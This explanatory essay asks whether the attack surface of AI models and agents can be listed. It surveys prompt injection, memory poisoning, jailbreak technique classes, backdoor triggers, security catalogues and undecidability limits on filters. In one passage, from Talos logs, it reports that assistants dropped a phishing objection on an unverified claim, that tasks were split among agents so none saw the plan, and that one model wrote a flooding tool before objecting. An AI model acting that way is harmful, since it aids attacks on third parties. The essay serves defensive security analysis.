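# Can the attack surface of a general-purpose AI model be enumerated?

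## What an attack surface is and what could be listed for a general-purpose model

In computer security, the attack surface of a system is the set of points and means by which an attacker can send something into it, take something out of it or affect it. Security engineers list the places where an outsider can reach the system, test each one, close those that nobody needs, and limit their security claims to what the list covers. It is much less clear how to do this for a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Such a model accepts any text, and nobody, including its developer, has a full catalogue of what it can do. People therefore disagree about whether anyone can list its attack surface at all, and about how far a security claim can be trusted if the list is incomplete.

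### From a count of Windows features to a general term

Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, introduced the term "attack surface" to software security in February 2003. His group wanted to know how much more secure the next version of Windows was than the one on sale, but found that nobody in the industry could define the answer. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) proposed measuring exposure instead. He reviewed past vulnerabilities and listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers of Windows target, including open network sockets, services that run by default and enabled guest accounts. He weighted each kind from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one, and a system's score was the weighted count of these features. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9.

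Howard pointed out that a lower score meant fewer things to attack, not better code. Counting them was appealing because nobody had to predict the attack. Howard assumed there were "attacks and attack methods we do not know about yet", and those cannot exploit a feature that is switched off either. An unknown unknown is a failure that is missing from the testers' list and of a kind they had not thought to look for. The attack surface began as a way to cope with unknown unknowns without having to find them.

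Later that year Howard, Jon Pincus of Microsoft Research and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a more formal account, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, the founding paper on attack surfaces. It described the surface along three dimensions: the programs and data that an attacker wants to control or uses on the way, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights that restrict their use. The three researchers added three script-running features to the original 17 but acknowledged that the 20 still missed some, such as programs that start automatically when somebody opens a certain type of file. They therefore made only relative claims, of the form that one version of Windows is more secure than another with respect to these 20 features. Their advice was to "start counting what is countable". Wing and a student later built a formal metric on this work.

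The standard definition of *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) sorted 644 works that used the phrase and found that 459 of them, or 71%, neither defined it nor cited a definition. Another 86 cited a definition, 48 gave one, and 51 were irrelevant. Excluding the irrelevant works raises the 71% to 77%. Only 19 of the works with definitions had been cited for them, and the reviewers drew six themes from those 19.

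The *features* definitions treat the attack surface as an explicit list of things open to attack, such as ports and services, which is what Howard first meant by the term. The *methods* definitions cover a system's code, channels and data without naming particular features, while the *flows* definitions cover only the paths along which data and control move. The *adversaries* definitions count every way an attacker could do damage. The *reachable vulnerabilities* definitions count only the actual flaws that an outsider can get at, so by these definitions a system without flaws has no attack surface. The *barriers* definitions instead use the term for defences such as firewalls.

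Some of the disagreement about AI models starts with these definitions. Someone could list a chatbot's features in an afternoon, but would have trouble listing every possible way of doing damage even for Windows. The reviewers ran their searches in mid-2016, before the current language models existed, and usage does not seem to have become more precise since. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) uses the term for an operator's standing instructions to an email-handling model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the security of AI systems that use tools, lists ten "attack surfaces" in a single system. In stricter usage, these are ten entry points on one surface. An entry point is a place where outside data reaches the system, such as a chat box, a retrieved web page, or a tool's reply.

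### An email assistant and the people who might attack it

An assistant that reads its user's mail, searches the web, keeps notes between sessions and can send messages is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analyze a similar assistant, for email and calendar, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They start from a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and know, and what they want. The attacker here is a stranger who can send the user an email or a calendar invitation, and who may want to extract confidential information, send messages in the user's name, or delete or hide a message the user needs to see.

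The stranger's tool is prompt injection: an instruction planted in content the model reads, which makes it act against its user or operator. People often confuse this with a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about the mix-up in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. For anyone drawing up a list the difference matters a good deal, because it moves the attacker. Behind a jailbreak sits the user, typing into the chat box. With prompt injection the user is usually the victim, and the entry point is whatever the assistant happens to read. (Usage varies here as well: Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to hostile input from users and from third parties alike.)

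They also argue that the user of an email assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, since it can reach only what the user can already reach. This is right about the mailbox but less obviously right about the model, which might help a determined user write a convincing fraud letter. Whether the chat box belongs on the list of entry points depends on whether the threat model covers misuse of the model or only access to the mailbox.

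*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent, with no special privileges. By chatting with the agent, this user plants malicious records in its long-term memory, which affect someone else's session later. The main entry point in that case is the chat box. A personal assistant with one trusted user has no such attacker, but a stranger's email could still get into its memory and affect what it does days later. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) tests agents whose memory already contains hostile content, so its results on memory show how agents respond to that content but not how hard it is to plant.

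A result of this sort supports a surface-bounded claim, which is a security claim that holds only for a stated list of entry points, attackers, attacks or harms. For the email assistant, the claim might be that in 2,000 attempts with six known types of attack, an outsider who could only send email never got the assistant to forward mail to an unknown address. The claim does not cover attacks through web pages or the notes, other types of attack, or other harms such as deleting mail.

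*Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, concentrates on threats from untrusted outside content. It treats the operating system, the hardware and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as trusted, and it excludes attacks on the model's internal parameters. It counts adversarial prefix optimisation, in which a program searches for a string that steers the model, as one of these attacks. But the string is text that could arrive in an ordinary email, so the analysis excludes some attacks that could come through outside content.

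### Entry points, inputs, techniques and harms

People who disagree about whether the attack surface can be listed may have different lists in mind. At least four are possible, and they differ enormously in length.

A list of entry points is short. For the email assistant, it includes the chat box, incoming mail with attachments and invitations, web pages, the notes, and replies from tools. A careful engineer would add the suppliers of the model and the surrounding software. Dehghantanha groups the routes of attack on agents in general into eight classes. *ClawSafety* (2026), a test suite for agents that work with files, email, the web and code, uses three: email, web content, and the skill files that tell the agent how to do particular jobs. The counts differ mostly because the lists differ in scope and in how finely they divide the same system.

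Howard pointed out in 2003 that a short list can be misleading, because a developer could lower a product's score without making it any safer by routing many functions through one counted point. A language model is designed this way, with one text box giving access to translation, programming, legal advice and whatever else the model learned in training. A reader who sees "chat box" on a list of entry points therefore learns very little about what the model can do.

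The list of possible inputs is of another order. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500.

For comparison, the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, and a machine that had tried a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. A 100-token input is only as long as a short email, while an agent may read dozens of web pages in one task. Most of the 10^500 possible 100-token strings are gibberish, but gibberish can still be harmful. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) describes automated searches for strings that make a model comply, and it treats fluent wording as an optional condition that an attacker can add.

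People can list attack techniques, but the list keeps growing. NIST sorts prompt-based attacks on a model into automatic optimisation, manual methods such as role-play, encodings or translation into a less common language, and attacks that a second model writes. These are types that somebody has already tried. Conventional software has the same problem. Integer overflow attacks exploit numbers too large for the space a program reserves for them. Howard recalled in *Attack Surface* (2004) that hardly anyone had heard of these attacks four years earlier, but that they had since become fashionable. Even a thorough list of techniques from 2000 would have left them out.

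Capabilities and harms are the hardest to list. *ClawSafety* rightly separates them from the channels and names five kinds of harmful action, from leaking data to destroying it. Dehghantanha lists seven attacker goals, but one of them, bypassing safety rules, covers any output that breaks policy and so would need a list of its own. The NIST taxonomy has a category for attacks that get round a model's restrictions, but it deliberately leaves open which kinds of misuse the restrictions should prevent, on the grounds that the techniques are much the same whatever the misuse. This is a sensible way to classify techniques, but it means the section on jailbreaks doesn't tell a reader what a jailbroken model could do. The email assistant can take only a few actions (search, save a note, send a message), but nobody has a list of everything the message might contain.

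### Why the number of inputs is not the whole difficulty

Ordinary programs have vast input spaces too. A 512-byte field can hold about 10^1233 different values, far more than the number of possible 100-token prompts, and engineers test such fields every day.

They manage because the program treats most of those contents alike. Howard and colleagues give the example of a program that should process any string of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, a longer string can insert code that the machine then runs. For this flaw, one length check sorts every possible string into two classes. A tester can try a string of 512 characters and one of 513, and anybody who reads the check can see that it also covers the strings nobody tried. The example comes from a real 2002 flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. Attackers could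 reach this single mistake through two entry points, the browser and the mail program.

Databases offer a closer comparison with language models. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The fix was to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of tokens, and it only predicts the next one. Nothing inside it marks where instructions stop and data begins. In the post's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV that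 tells the screening model to approve it, and the model may do so.

So there is no known rule that, like the length check, sorts all possible emails into those the assistant will only read and those it will obey. David C argues that blocking known phrases does little because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". The number is finite for a prompt of limited length, but 10^500 is still far too many to list. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give instructions priority over data, or by marking the data as data. Similar prompts also tend to get similar answers, and every tester of models relies on that, but nobody can point to a line of code that guarantees it for the next email.

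### How people test, and four views of what the tests can show

Testers have a method for each kind of list. Enumeration-based testing tries known attacks at each entry point. Fuzzing tests the input space by generating very many inputs and checking for failures. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its failures, and in automated red-teaming a program or another model does the attacking. The strongest version of red-teaming uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises against the particular defence in place. Elicitation tests capabilities by drawing out the best performance a model can give on a task, using prompts, tools, computing time or further training. All of these methods need a failure test, which is a rule, program or judge that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

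Testers often report results as an attack success rate, which depends on whether they count attempts or test cases. Suppose an attack works on 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If the tester makes ten attempts at every test case and counts a case as lost when any of them succeeds, as Dehghantanha recommends for approximating a real attacker's advantage, the success rate per case is about 65%.

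Researchers disagree about what such results imply. One view is that the surface can be listed if the list covers entry points, attackers and forbidden effects rather than individual sentences, and that a claim limited to such a list is as good as a security claim can be. Another is that no list can be complete, because attackers keep inventing techniques, nobody knows all that a model can do, and mathematics limits what anyone can prove about programs in general. Some researchers accept the gaps and use known failures to estimate the residual risk, which is the chance of a failure that testing has not revealed. Others would put the effort into searching, with models attacking models for as long as the system is in use, and would treat any list as a record of what the search has found so far.

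## The view that the surface can be listed

People who favour a list argue from how engineers build systems. A program receives outside data only where someone has written code to receive it. The email assistant reads calendar invitations because a developer connected it to a calendar, and the developer can find and remove that connection. A list of entry points can therefore be complete even if a list of attacks never is. Howard's point about features that are switched off applies here too, because nobody can attack through a closed entry point, however many different emails a stranger could write.

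A stated list also gives outsiders something to check. Nobody knows which test would disprove a company's bare claim that its assistant is secure. But if the company makes a surface-bounded claim, such as the one about 2,000 attempts by email, others can repeat the attempts and see that it left out web pages.

### How Manadhata and Wing measure an attack surface

Howard's count of Windows features depended on what he knew about past attacks. Jeannette Wing and her student Pratyusa Manadhata thought such counts relied too much on intuition and were hard for others to repeat. They wanted a method that would work on any program, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) set it out in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*.

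The method begins with a model of the system and its surroundings: a user (the attacker), a store of data such as files, and all the other systems it communicates with. The system is modeled as an input/output automaton, a machine that moves from state to state through actions, some of which are inputs from its surroundings and some outputs to them. A run is a sequence of these states and actions. In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing used this model to prove that a system with a larger attack surface allows more runs that an attacker can use. These runs are opportunities for attack, and some systems with a large surface have few actual flaws.

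The analyst then collects three sets of things:

- **Methods** are the functions in the program through which data enters or leaves. Manadhata and Wing call these functions entry points and exit points, so their unit is finer than a chat box or a mailbox. A function that takes a login from a user is a direct entry point, and one that receives the login from that function is an indirect entry point.
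- **Channels** are the connections an attacker can use, such as an open network socket.
- **Untrusted data items** are lasting things that both the attacker and the system can reach, such as files, cookies and database records. An attacker can write to a file today and wait for the system to read it.

Each item gets a weight, which is its damage potential divided by the effort of reaching it. A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, because an attacker who takes it over gains those privileges. The effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The analyst adds up the weights within each set and keeps the three totals apart:

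attack surface = (sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over data items).

Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, each with roughly 33,000 lines of relevant code. They gave full control of the machine a damage value of 5 and an ordinary user's rights a value of 3. Reaching a function that answers strangers cost an effort of 1, and reaching one behind a user's login cost 3. Courier had 56 entry and exit points that ran with full control and answered strangers, 31 that ran with full control after a login, and 142 that ran with a user's rights after a login. Its total for methods is therefore

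56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3 = 473.67.

The researchers printed 522.00 for this sum, apparently by mistake, but Courier scores higher than Cyrus either way.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 as printed (the terms add up to 473.67) | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Cyrus has the smaller attack surface for methods and data, but Courier has the smaller one for channels because Cyrus opens an extra connection for editing mail filters. These measurements don't give an overall ranking, so the choice depends on the threat. Cyrus is the better choice for someone who fears that an attacker will take over the machine, because methods are the relevant measure for that threat, and Courier is better for someone worried about open connections.

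The weights are a matter of judgment, so the researchers varied them. Courier kept the larger total for methods under almost every weighting because it had far more entry and exit points. Two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, were much closer, with 107 and 109 entry and exit points. Wu-FTPD had the larger total when the privilege levels differed little in weight, but ProFTPD did when they differed a lot. With the original weights, Wu-FTPD scored 392.33 for methods and ProFTPD scored 312.99. Manadhata and Wing found that public databases also recorded more vulnerability bulletins for Wu-FTPD. That agrees with the metric, but it is only one pair of programs, and a widely used program may attract more bulletins regardless of its design.

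Even for these small programs the lists were incomplete, although the researchers were specialists and had the source code. An engineer can in principle list every entry point in a program, but the researchers had no tool that could follow data from one function to the next, so they found only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none in the file-transfer servers. They found channels by watching the programs run, which could miss a channel that opens only occasionally. They also left out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from something like the time a computation takes.

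### What a list did for Windows 8

An incomplete list can still help testers decide where to look. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues built one automatically for Windows 8. When software crashes, the system can save a stack trace, a record of which functions were running and which called which. The researchers took traces from customers' machines and from Microsoft's own fuzzing, removed crashes caused by hardware faults, and listed all the code that appeared in the remaining traces.

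The list contained 48.4% of the binaries (compiled program files) in Windows 8, and those binaries held 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary on the list had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as a binary off it. This is good evidence for the practical side of the case, since a security team could skip about half the binaries and miss only about one in 18 known vulnerabilities.

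Some of the concentration may come from where people looked. Fuzzing both produces crash traces and uncovers vulnerabilities, so code that Microsoft fuzzed heavily was more likely to appear in both counts. Half of Windows is also still a lot of code. The researchers used the list to narrow a statistical model's search for vulnerable binaries, but the share of vulnerable binaries it found rose only from 7% to 10%.

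Nobody can divide a language model into exposed and unexposed parts in this way, because text from every entry point passes through the same network. The Windows result applies more naturally to the software around the model, such as its mail and calendar connections, tools and stored notes.

### The entry points of an agent

Researchers have begun to list that surrounding software for AI agents. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers for *A Survey on Agentic Security* and sorted the attacks they found by the place where each one enters. They use eight entry points:

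- the user's query
- the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions
- documents the agent retrieves from a store
- observations of its environment, such as a web page or a screen
- replies from tools
- messages from other agents
- long-term memory
- the agent's own reflections, which it reads back as input

Of the 86 papers on threats, 74 described an attack through a particular entry point. The query and the system prompt together accounted for 56.8% of the attacks. Tool replies were an entry point in 24 papers, environment observations in 20, retrieved documents in 17 and messages between agents in five. No paper described an attack through the reflections. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that convenience explains much of this pattern, since a researcher can attack a chat box without building tools or a memory. Of 25 papers that offer benchmarks (standard sets of tests),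 14 covered tool replies, one covered memory, and none covered messages between agents.

These counts support the case for listing, because nobody can notice a gap in the testing without a list to compare it with. The zero for reflections is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker can't write an agent's reflections directly and has to influence them through something else the agent reads. By the stricter definition, which requires outside data to arrive at an entry point, reflections are a place where an attack might take effect, not a separate way in.

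A developer who tests only one entry point can also badly underestimate the risk at another. Shahriar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The attack success rate for a set of harmful tasks was 12% in an ordinary chat and 74% when the model controlled a web browser and received the requests directly.

Dehghantanha organises the surface by the stages of an agent's work, from the prompt through retrieval, tools, cloud services and memory to other agents and the supply chain. For each stage, the survey records what an attacker needs beforehand and how long the foothold lasts. A hostile instruction in a prompt normally lasts for one session. One in a document index can stay until somebody cleans the index, and one in a software component can return with every update. Knowing how long a foothold lasts helps a defender decide what to recheck after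 an attack appears to be over.

Together the two surveys cover nearly everything needed for a list of the email assistant's entry points.

| Entry point | What arrives there | Who can put something there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Requests, pasted text, uploaded files | The user, and whoever wrote what the user pastes |
| Standing instructions | The operator's rules for the assistant | The operator's staff |
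| Text of new email | Sender names, subject lines, messages, quoted threads | Anyone who has the address |
| Attachments and images | Documents, pictures, scans | Anyone who has the address |
| Calendar invitations | Titles, descriptions, names of guests | Anyone who can send an invitation |
| Stored mail | Old messages that a search brings back | Anyone who has ever written to the user |
| Web pages and search results | Articles, comments, hidden page text | Site owners and anyone who can post there |
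| Notes | Text saved in earlier sessions | The assistant, under the influence of anything else it has read |
| Tool replies | Results and error messages from the mail, calendar and search services | Those services, or somebody who has broken into them |
| Tool descriptions | Text explaining to the model what each tool does | The suppliers of the tools |
| Other agents | Requests and answers, if the assistant works with any | The owners of those agents, or somebody who controls one |
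| Updates | New model weights and software components | Suppliers, or somebody who has broken into one |

Shahriar and colleagues count poisoned tool descriptions under tool replies. These descriptions have their own row here because they come from a different party than the replies do, and the model may read them before it uses any tool.

Manadhata and Wing would add exit points, which the eight-part list leaves out. The assistant can leak data in the messages it sends, its search queries and the web addresses it requests. An answer on the user's screen can also leak data if it links to an outside image that the mail program loads automatically. Manadhata and Wing would give new email a heavy weight, because sending it takes no access rights and the model that reads it can use every tool the assistant has.

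Dehghantanha proposes a related measure called privilege-escalation distance. The analyst draws the system as a graph and counts the steps on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. For the assistant, one such path runs from the email to the model to the sending tool, a distance of two. A filter between the email and the model would raise the distance to three. In the basic version, every step counts the same, so a filter that stops half of all attacks lengthens the path as much as one that stops nearly all of them.

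### How the public catalogues grow

Catalogues of attacks and risks cover many systems, whereas a list of entry points describes only one. Testers use the catalogues to decide what to try at each entry point. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Hundreds of people contributed to the latest edition, published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection still ranks first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, which means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires.

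Earlier editions relied on the judgment of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The project's co-founder Steve Wilson said this was the first time they had enough data to influence the decisions, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The incidents count for one quarter of the ranking, and the practitioners' vote still counts for the rest.

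The two sources differed on prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, but on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by Invicti (2026), another security company. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks or if companies fixed their own assistants without reporting anything. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident record, so a catalogue based only on experts' worries would have underrated a failure that was already happening.

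The revisions reveal other gaps. *OWASP LLM Top 10*, an article on the programming site Real Python, lists the main changes. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added the leaking of system prompts and weaknesses in the databases from which models retrieve documents. The 2026 edition kept ten categories but widened the one on system prompts to cover everything the user isn't meant to see, including descriptions of tools. Dehghantanha compared the survey's categories with the 2025 edition and found that the edition had no dedicated category for an agent's memory or for messages between agents. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025, and it expanded the 2026 entry on prompt injection to include instructions that persist in memory. Before these additions, a company could have tested its email assistant against every category in the 2025 edition without examining the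 notes.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a much longer catalogue called ATLAS. It lists attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage), the techniques they use to achieve them, and case studies. The October 2021 version had 30 techniques, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). By September 2025 there were 66 techniques, and each was graded by the evidence behind it, starting with techniques that researchers had shown to be feasible (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Two months later there were 84 (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*).

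The jump from 66 to 84 techniques in two months came partly from MITRE catching up with AI agents and perhaps partly from dividing techniques more finely, so it doesn't mean that attackers invented 18 techniques that autumn. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes how the list was expanded. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, took part in the latest phase of a project that began in 2024. It added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. Anybody can propose an entry, and MITRE now publishes updates every month.

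MITRE has also started issuing rapid reports on new incidents. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without constant human oversight, raised security concerns, MITRE (2026) mapped the attack patterns to ATLAS and looked for techniques that many attacks depend on. A defender who blocks one of those techniques can interrupt several attacks. This is one of the better uses of a catalogue, and it works even if the catalogue is incomplete.

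NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks depends on what researchers have published, just as ATLAS depends on submissions and OWASP on votes and reported incidents. The 2026 OWASP edition links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents on AI risk, and states which version of each it used. Stating versions is useful for surface-bounded claims because "tested against the OWASP list" means something different with each edition unless the claim names the edition.

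### What attackers typed

A catalogue can include only attacks that somebody has already seen or thought of. How much this matters depends partly on how often real attackers do something new. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published unusually direct evidence on this in August 2026. It collected prompt logs from machines on which hackers had used AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had exposed the logs by accident, as Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

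Talos found that hackers claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or described the work as a security contest or a paid search for flaws. Some split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Others saved a general authorisation in the assistant's memory so that they didn't have to argue for it again in each session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. The methods hackers used often worked, and a tester could have listed every type beforehand.

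In one case, an assistant objected that a bulk-mail scheme came close to phishing. The operator said the addresses belonged to former users of the service, and the assistant dropped its objection without checking. Another group built a toolkit called Hephaestus, which divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents and described their tasks in neutral language. No agent had the whole plan, and Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. Models did refuse in other cases. One pushed back against a man building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version.

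People who favour lists find this evidence encouraging because it suggests what to test first. If most attackers use familiar methods, a developer who tests those methods thoroughly and fixes the failures will stop a good deal of real misuse. Searching for exotic attacks makes little sense while a familiar one, such as an unverified claim of ownership, still works.

This evidence may not be representative, because hackers who leave their logs exposed are probably less careful than average, and careful hackers may also use better methods. Talos doesn't report how many attempts of each type succeeded, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from its account. All the cases involve users who misused a model themselves, so they don't show whether strangers who attack other people's assistants by prompt injection also stick to familiar methods. Hackers also had little reason to invent new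 methods while the simple ones worked, and they might do so if developers blocked those.

### Covering a category and covering the attacks in it

The Talos logs also point to the main weakness of this view, which is that naming a type of attack falls far short of stopping every attack of that type. Developers had known for years that people lie about their intentions to get help, but the lies still worked.

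In conventional software, a single length check can cover a whole category of attack. Developers have no such check for "hostile instructions in an email", so they have to sample. Dehghantanha suggests running a fixed number of trials for each route of attack, for example 100, and reporting the statistical uncertainty. That would be 800 trials for the eight routes in that survey. The results would cover every route, but only with a small sample from each.

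A sample can mislead because attacks in the same category differ a lot in how often they succeed. Shahriar and colleagues describe a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with 2,000 test cases for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The average attack success rate was about 40%, but the most effective of the 12 types of attack reached about 76%. A tester who happened to choose the weaker types could fill in the row for tools with a reassuringly low number, while an attacker would choose the strongest type or design a new one against the particular defence.

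Attackers can also combine entry points. For example, a memory attack that starts with an email also uses the notes. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a benchmark can't detect such an attack if it clears the agent's context between tasks. Testing the twelve entry points in the table one at a time would miss it too. If the tester plants something through one entry point and triggers it through another, there are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, not counting variations in wording.

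Defenders of the list can accept all this and limit their claims to the attacks they tested. They can say "The assistant resisted these 100 injections by email", which is either true or false of the sample, instead of "The assistant resists prompt injection by email", which covers a whole category and can't be established by any sample of attacks. The narrower claim is less useful to a buyer, who wants to know about the next email, but it accurately describes what the testers did.

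They can also rely on the parts of the list that don't depend on predicting attacks. If the developer disconnects the calendar, no hostile invitation can reach the model, however cleverly it is worded. The developer can't disconnect new email, because reading it is the assistant's job. For entry points like that, OWASP's 2026 edition advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks". The list then covers what the assistant can do rather than what it reads.

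## The view that no list can be complete

People who think no list can be complete argue that no amount of listing or testing will let a buyer predict how the model will respond to the next email. They rely partly on the experience of software testers and partly on theorems about the limits of using one program to analyze another.

### A finite test and a claim about every input

A claim such as "the assistant never forwards mail to a stranger" covers every possible input, but testers can try only finitely many. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) start from Symons and Horner's earlier work on ordinary software, which described a "path-complexity catastrophe". A program with one yes-or-no branch has two paths through it. A program with 50 such branches in a row can have 2^50, or about 10^15, and a tester who tried a million paths a second would need about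 36 years to try them all. Each extra branch doubles the time, so doubling the number of machines only makes up for one more branch.

Testers can run a sample instead and calculate a failure rate. But to extend that rate to the untested paths, they have to assume something about where the errors are, and they can't check the assumption without running those paths.

Spelda and Stritecky think the same is true of language models. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, attack it, train it again on the failures they found, and repeat. After each round, nobody knows how many failures are left. A model poisoned during training to misbehave only on a secret trigger can pass every test that lacks the trigger.

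In ordinary software, engineers can often get round this by reading the code, as with the length check. To show that AI has no such shortcut, the sceptics need a claim about all possible methods of analysis, which they look for in computability theory.

### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists.

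In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. Mathematicians call these properties undecidable. The theorem covers "never sends a password to a stranger" but not "has at most 100 lines", which concerns the program's text.

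The proof pairs any program M with a new program that runs M silently and then, if M stops, emails the password to a stranger. The new program is harmful exactly when M stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applied this construction to the question of whether a machine will harm humans, and several later papers build on it.

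### Filters on what a model writes

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask when a filter can be exact, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They assume that the policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings, that the filter is a program that always returns a decision, and that the model is "full", meaning that it can produce any finite string given the right prompt. Under these assumptions, an exact filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden.

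The interesting half of the proof is short:

1. Take any string and try prompts and random seeds in a fixed order until the model produces it. Because the model is full, this search always ends.
2. Give the filter that prompt and that string.
3. If the filter is exact, its verdict settles whether the string is forbidden.

The search and the filter together would thus decide the policy. If the policy is undecidable, no exact filter exists. Every filter then makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, an engineer could make it exact by adding a table of exceptions. A filter that never lets a forbidden string through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

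A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, but no filter can do the same for a ban on programs that perform a harmful action when run, because that property is undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove a version of Rice's theorem for this case, since the original covers the results that programs return and not the actions they take while running. They prove a similar result for messages that lead the reader to do harm, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

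### Rulebooks for the programs agents write

An email assistant might write a small program to sort the mailbox, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether to run it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper with one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The paper's theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that the rules depend only on the programs' visible behaviour.

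If the rule is never to perform a certain action, only the rulebook of forbidden programs can be complete. A violation happens after some number of steps, and that number serves as the certificate. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a permitted-or-forbidden question that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when he wrote in November 2026. His program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Neither rulebook can be complete for two other rules: that the output must not depend on a secret, and that every request must eventually get an answer.

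The omitted programs don't have to be enormous. Given any sound rulebook of permitted programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program never performs that action. The program is safe but missing from the rulebook, and it is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates.

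### Certifying a general system

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the argument to whole AI systems. If a system can carry out any computation and its inputs have no size limit, Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for certifying that it behaves safely.

One response to undecidability is to insist on finite systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but propose building models from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and requiring that they always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a basic logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures.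 Exhaustive search can certify one fixed configuration, but no general procedure can certify a safety property across every finite configuration. Even for one configuration, exhaustive search may be impractical. Chess, for example, has around 10^44 positions, too many to check.

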